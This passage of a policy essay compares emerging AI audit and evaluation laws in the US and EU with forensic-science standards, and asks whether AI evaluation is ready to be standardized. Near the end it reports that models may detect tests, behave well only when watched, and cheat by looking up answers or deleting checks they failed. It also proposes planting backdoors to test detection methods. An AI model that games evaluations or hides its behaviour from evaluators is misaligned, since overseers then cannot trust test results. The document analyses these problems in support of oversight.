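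The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

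Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. Until European standards for this testing are ready, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Proposals in Washington

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would have gone further than any state. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the introduced version, IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. The department's AI testing centre (then CAISI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

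Lori Trahan, the bill's lead sponsor, has since revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. Transformer also describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three was law on December 4, and this Congress ends in early January.

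Under the Great American AI Act, Trahan's earlier draft with Jay Obernolte, CAISI would license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. The IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. This would protect honest IVOs from angry developers, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an IVO that had carelessly passed it. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which might stop the Illinois audits before they begin. The three proposals that Transformer describes would leave stronger state laws in place.

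The Trump administration's voluntary testing framework has no outside verifier. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes it for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified test and decide which models it covers. Liu recommends that federally funded research centres, which already handle classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers, check the government's assessments. The FBI has a similar double role over DNA laboratories, but its standards are public and outside auditors check compliance.

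### Auditing before there is a standard

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the law doesn't define. In accounting, it refers to published rules on how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the findings. An AI auditor could borrow many of these rules, but they would not help the auditor decide whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good.

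Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test before release and whether senior managers saw the result. This would catch a developer that skipped the test to meet a deadline. But if the test consisted of twenty easy questions, the auditor would have no agreed minimum for judging whether it was adequate. Another auditor might review the same records the next year and reach a different conclusion.

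California has a similar problem one step earlier, because it must decide who is competent to verify AI systems while applicants propose the methods. Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards. The researchers add that no institution yet certifies AI evaluators, and that even a skilled evaluator can get a misleading result from a bad method. They suggest that officials first approve IVOs on criteria they can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, and require validated methods once these exist.

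There is a case for starting audits anyway. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the Illinois law as a move from making companies describe their safety work to making them show that it operates as intended. Even a limited audit can make them show some of this, and disagreements between auditors would show where a standard is most needed. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and called the California laws a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

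Congress filled the same gap for DNA laboratories in 1994 by giving existing guidelines legal force until the FBI Director issued standards. The EU's code of practice serves a similar purpose. Illinois named no interim text, so its auditors will have to work out among themselves what is generally accepted.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. California also lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses, at market rates. Both states forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

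In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose to end this kind of shopping with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. They prefer private auditors under public oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But they would make the fees optional, so the developers with the most to hide could presumably stay out and keep choosing their own evaluators.

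Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. An oversight body would decide which IVOs were qualified, and a separately governed fund would handle the money and the assignments. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. Companies pay into the fund in advance, with larger fees for more complicated work.
2. Qualified IVOs bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
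3. A committee rejects inadequate plans, compares the cost of the rest and chooses an IVO. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification but can't pick a replacement.
4. The fund pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
5. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public receives a statement of the result and its limits.

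If the company withheld evidence, an arbitrator could order the company to hand it over. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

The main model for this design is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. Those companies and brokers must fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees its budget. The board inspects samples of auditors' work. Kalkar and colleagues want similar inspections of AI evaluations, chosen partly at random and partly in response to complaints. These inspections would check evaluators' work as well as their credentials, which did little to reveal the hidden results at Washington's crime laboratory.

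The accounting board does not assign auditors, however. Listed companies still choose and pay their own, so the most important part of both AI proposals, assigning evaluators, goes beyond the accounting precedent. Assignment also requires a larger profession than AI evaluation has now. If only five organizations could test a model for biological risks and three had ties to its developer, the committee could choose from only two. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on grants for new evaluators, but this would take years to help.

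Voluntary funds have a different weakness, which is that the recipient depends on the donor for more money. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board will need more from Meta when the trust runs out. A compulsory fee would remove that dependence, though Congress or a state would have to pass it over the likely objections of the companies paying it.

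### Cost, secrecy and immature methods

The cost depends on what evaluators have to check. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and they cite a count that found the leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average. Fully testing every release would therefore mean about six evaluations a year for each company. Illinois requires one audit a year of the company's procedures rather than of each model. That is much cheaper, but a dangerous model could be on sale for months before an auditor looked at how the company had tested it.

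Overlapping laws could add to the cost. The California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* analysis records an objection that coordinating responsibilities might make the register more expensive to run. California has tried to limit duplication by telling its agency to accept, where practicable, reports written for similar requirements. Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if Congress passes one. Neither provision makes an audit cheap, but the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois exempts small companies.

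Secrecy is harder to deal with. An Illinois auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can remove trade secrets and security details from the audit report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The company must keep that version for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator might obtain it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general may need the redacted details to decide whether to sue.

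Developers have secrets worth protecting, including details that could help an attacker. This justifies controlling who reads a report, but it is a poor reason to withhold the report from the regulator. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving regulators and courts the full findings when a company had to correct something, under the same security rules as the evaluators.

Critics can also object that a legal standard would freeze methods that are still changing. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2024, in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory testing and for powers to block unsafe models.

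A binding standard is more likely to become outdated if legislators write a particular test into a statute than if they give someone a duty to maintain the standard. Congress gave that duty to the FBI Director, whose DNA rules have changed several times without a new law. Revision also has to be quick. An AI evaluation standard that took as long as OSAC's fiber guide would be out of date before anyone could use it.

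### The nearest forensic counterparts

| Law or bill | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure | Nearest forensic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer writes its own framework | An auditor the developer hires | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Accreditation required by law |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own tests | A state agency checks the verifiers | The verifier can lose its approval | Texas's power to decide which accreditors count |
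| California AB 1405 | The state sets rules of conduct for auditors | The same agency | Removal from the register | Texas licenses for analysts |
| Connecticut pilot | The state | Up to five approved verifiers | The company gets no help in court | Judges who give weight to compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | Each developer writes its own framework | State officials, without an auditor | Same fines as Illinois | Texas laboratories' duty to report their own misconduct |
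| EU AI Act | A code of practice for now, European standards later | The European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or limits on sale | Access to the DNA database |
| FRONTIER AI Act, July version (not law) | CAISI | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Revised version would let the government block a dangerous model | The federal DNA rules |

Among the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act most resembles the forensic rules that worked. DNA laboratories accepted strict standards because they wanted to search the national database, and AI developers want to sell in Europe. A public authority can withdraw access to the database or the market. The European Commission can also act against a particular model, much as England's forensic regulator can ban a laboratory from doing work that endangers a trial.

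The resemblance is incomplete, because an outside auditor visits every DNA laboratory at least every two years, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, while the European Commission evaluates a model only when it decides to. Restricting a popular product would also be much more contentious than suspending one laboratory's access to a database. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how readily it will use them.

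Illinois has regular outside audits, but only a small penalty and no common standard. The forensic record suggests that these audits could still become powerful if the state made more depend on passing them. In Texas, for example, courts can admit a forensic laboratory's work only if the laboratory is accredited. Illinois already requires large developers to file a statement before operating in the state, and its legislature could make a satisfactory audit a condition of filing. But without a common standard, an auditor chosen by the developer would decide what counts as satisfactory.

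## Is AI evaluation ready to be standardized, and where does the forensic comparison fail?

Illinois will need auditors to judge developers' safety work from 2028. A common standard would help them only if somebody knows how to test a model properly. Keller, Steed and Bergman call the study of testing methods measurement science in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

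Evaluators now have usable rules for simple question-and-answer tests, but they agree much less on how to test for the dangers the new laws address.

### The network's first guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guide in July 2026. The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software, often another language model.

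An evaluator first writes down why a test is needed and exactly what it should measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then looks for a test that measures this. A test cannot distinguish the best models if they all score near the top, and it may mislead if a model saw the questions in training. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data, but it warned against reading too much into the first results because there are still few datasets and tasks (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

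The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do. An evaluator who adjusts them on the same questions that produce the final score will probably overstate the model's ability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration and 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning, and reserving the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

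An evaluator with 200 questions who followed that advice would hold back between 40 and 60, which is too few to measure a score precisely. If a model got 25 of 50 right, its true score could be anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A larger test would narrow the range, and better statistics can help too. NIST tried a family of statistical models on results from 22 leading AI models and found that they often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

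The guide is more specific than the weak bloodstain standards. An auditor could check whether an evaluator kept the final questions separate, saved full records and compared the software's grades with human ones. But the network sets no minimum number of questions or repeated trials and does not say how closely the software and human graders must agree. It also does not explain how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still have no basis for calling a model safe.

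The larger gap is that the guide doesn't cover attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents that carry out long tasks, or tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The simulated network attack that British and American evaluators gave Kimi K3 was an agent test, so the guide doesn't cover it. The network refers readers to other publications on agents, including one by METR, and plans to deal with agents next, according to the British institute AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

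### How should anyone measure uplift?

The network also left out uplift studies. NIST published SP 2400-801, which covers these studies, on November 24, 2026, but it is an initial draft, so evaluators still have no settled federal guidance on them.

Researchers disagree about what an uplift study should produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a team that tested its procedure on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for such work. The team wanted to describe how an AI system changes what people do, partly because regulators did not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes from a different tradition and cites reporting rules written for medical research.

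A description may be enough for a developer deciding which safeguards to add, but a regulator that can block a model eventually has to decide whether to do so. A company would have good grounds to challenge a decision made without a threshold. NIST's guidance will be hard to use in regulation if it doesn't deal with thresholds.

### Results that expire

Fingerprint examiners compare prints much as they did decades ago, so judges can still use PCAST's 2016 report. AI findings don't keep as well.

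In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, language models did not improve novices' performance. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. The original result was therefore partly due to weak models, and we can infer little from it about the models available a year later.

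Political durability matters more for a standards body in AI than in forensic science. PCAST's report kept its value after the council that wrote it had ended, but an AI evaluation loses much of its value once the next model comes out, so the public needs a body that keeps testing.

Rapid progress in AI does less harm to general rules than to specific test questions. The advice to keep the final questions separate would have suited the models of 2024 and will probably suit those of 2028, while a particular set of questions may be too easy within months. A standards body could send the general rules through a slow consensus process, but questions sent through the same process would be useless by the time the body published them.

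The rule that each laboratory must validate DNA software on its own kinds of sample also suits AI evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want a finding about an AI system to apply only to the uses, users and setting the evaluator examined. A model that is safe as a writing assistant may be unsafe when a hospital connects it to patient records.

### A few rich companies

There are many crime laboratories, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. So an official with legal powers could ask each company what it does and check the answers.

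OSAC had to persuade hundreds of laboratories that nobody could compel, while an AI regulator would have to get only a few companies to comply. This weakens the case for letting practitioners control a standard so that they will adopt it. Without legal powers, though, and with so few companies, one refusal could leave a large share of the market untested.

Leading developers also can't plausibly claim, as some crime laboratories did over the fiber guide, that they lack the money for a useful precaution, but outside evaluators often can. The network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and go deeper if they find something. That is sensible, but a light test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. A standard that has to suit the poorest evaluator may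 be as undemanding as one written for the poorest laboratory, even though the companies being tested could afford much more.

### A model may notice the test

Unlike a fingerprint, which doesn't change when someone examines it, a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. The network warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this awareness. Models can also cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or deleting a check that they failed.

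Forensic examiners, like AI models, may behave differently when they know they are being tested. They may take more care than usual, which is why some laboratories use blind proficiency tests. Blind testing matters even more in AI evaluation, but it is harder to do. A laboratory manager has to fool a colleague once or twice a year, while an evaluator may need thousands of convincing situations and can't be sure afterwards that the model didn't detect the tests.

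Suppose a model misbehaves in 14 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 1.4 percent. In 300 of the runs, its output mentions that the run might be a test, and it never misbehaves in those runs. Its rate in the other 700 is 2 percent. Even that may be too low, because the model could have treated some of the 700 as tests without its output showing it. The network asks evaluators to report any mention of a possible test in a model's output, which would at least let readers see the difference between 1.4 and 2 percent.

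More test runs would not solve this. The error bounds that PCAST calculated shrink as the number of trials grows, but they assume that the trials resemble real work. If a model behaves well only under test, even a million clean runs would not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem, but it can be collected only after the public is exposed to the model. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release, using records of incidents and real-world use.

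### Nobody to cross-examine

Criminal defendants have a strong reason to challenge bad forensic evidence, and some, like Francisco Ortiz, have lawyers and experts who can challenge it. No one has a comparable role when an evaluator reports that a model is safe. The developer is pleased with the result, the evaluator has finished its work, and the people whom the model might harm aren't involved in the evaluation.

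Courts never reliably checked forensic methods, but critics could use published research in court cases. Without such cases, publishing an AI evaluation may achieve less than PCAST's report did, because fewer readers have both a reason to study it and a way to act on what they find.

Drug approval offers a good substitute, though the forensic record does not. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Government reviewers examine the company's trial data for weaknesses, much as an opposing lawyer would, but without anyone having to sue. An AI regulator could do the same only with enough skilled staff and full access to the evidence.

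Disclosure would help outsiders do part of this work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute, argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. The institute would still withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. A critic may need those same details, so some checking has to happen in private.

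### Tests without known answers

For ordinary abilities, AI evaluation is easier to validate than fingerprint comparison. The FBI's researchers could measure fingerprint examiners' errors because they knew which finger had made each print. AI evaluators can measure errors in many abilities the same way, since they know the right answers to chemistry questions, for example. They can also copy a model and run it thousands of times, which nobody can do with an examiner.

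Rare, catastrophic behaviour is harder to test for. Suppose a model would do something disastrous once in a million uses. If people used it ten million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day, yet a test of 1,000 runs would miss the problem 99.9 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below one in a million. That might be feasible for short questions but hardly for tasks that take hours.

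Evaluators could create test cases with known answers by secretly training a model to misbehave in rare circumstances and asking other evaluators to find the fault. This would come close to a black-box study, and it would reveal methods that can't find even a planted fault. But a method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise by accident, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a good score in a fingerprint study.

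PCAST's demand for measured error rates therefore applies fully to tests of common abilities, but evaluators can't meet it directly for catastrophes. Aviation has long dealt with accidents too rare for testing alone to rule out, and it relies heavily on independent investigation of crashes and near misses. For AI evaluation to use this approach, developers would need to report near misses, because the aim is to prevent a catastrophe before there is one to investigate.

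### Set standards now, or wait?

DNA analysis is the best forensic argument for acting early, because its first guidelines appeared while many laboratories were still validating the technique. Fingerprint examiners had testified for generations before anyone pressed them for an error rate, and by then they had careers and past convictions to defend. AI evaluation is still young, but companies are already starting to sell it, and each will have a reason to defend its own method. The comparison is imperfect, because DNA analysis also began with much better science.

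Early agreement would also give institutes shared practices, which AISI expects to make their results easier to compare. If two institutes test the same model with different prompts, nobody can tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the model or the prompts.

People who want to delay standardization can cite the network's own warning that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A standard would strengthen that tendency, because developers could run the standardized question test, report that they had complied, and neglect the agent tests that nobody had standardized. An early standard could also keep evaluators too narrowly focused on the model. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Kroll and others arguing that safety depends on how a system interacts with its surroundings, and so can't be inferred from a model's performance alone.

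NIST tried to avoid a single fixed test in the draft framework it released in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own evaluations. This suits a field in which a bank and a hospital need different tests, but it carries the same risk as the bloodstain validation standard, which let each laboratory decide what to measure.

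The case for acting early is strongest for rules about conduct, such as keeping records, holding back the final questions and reporting uncertainty, because an unnecessary rule of this kind would only waste some of evaluators' effort. Waiting makes the most sense for rules that treat passing a test as proof of safety. Evaluators can't yet validate such rules for agents or for rare behaviour, and a wrong one could let a dangerous model reach the public with an official endorsement.

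Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, which limits how long anyone can wait for better methods, and the network has not yet published its guidance on agents. Until those methods exist, an auditor can report that a company ran the agent tests it promised and add that nobody has established how well those tests work.
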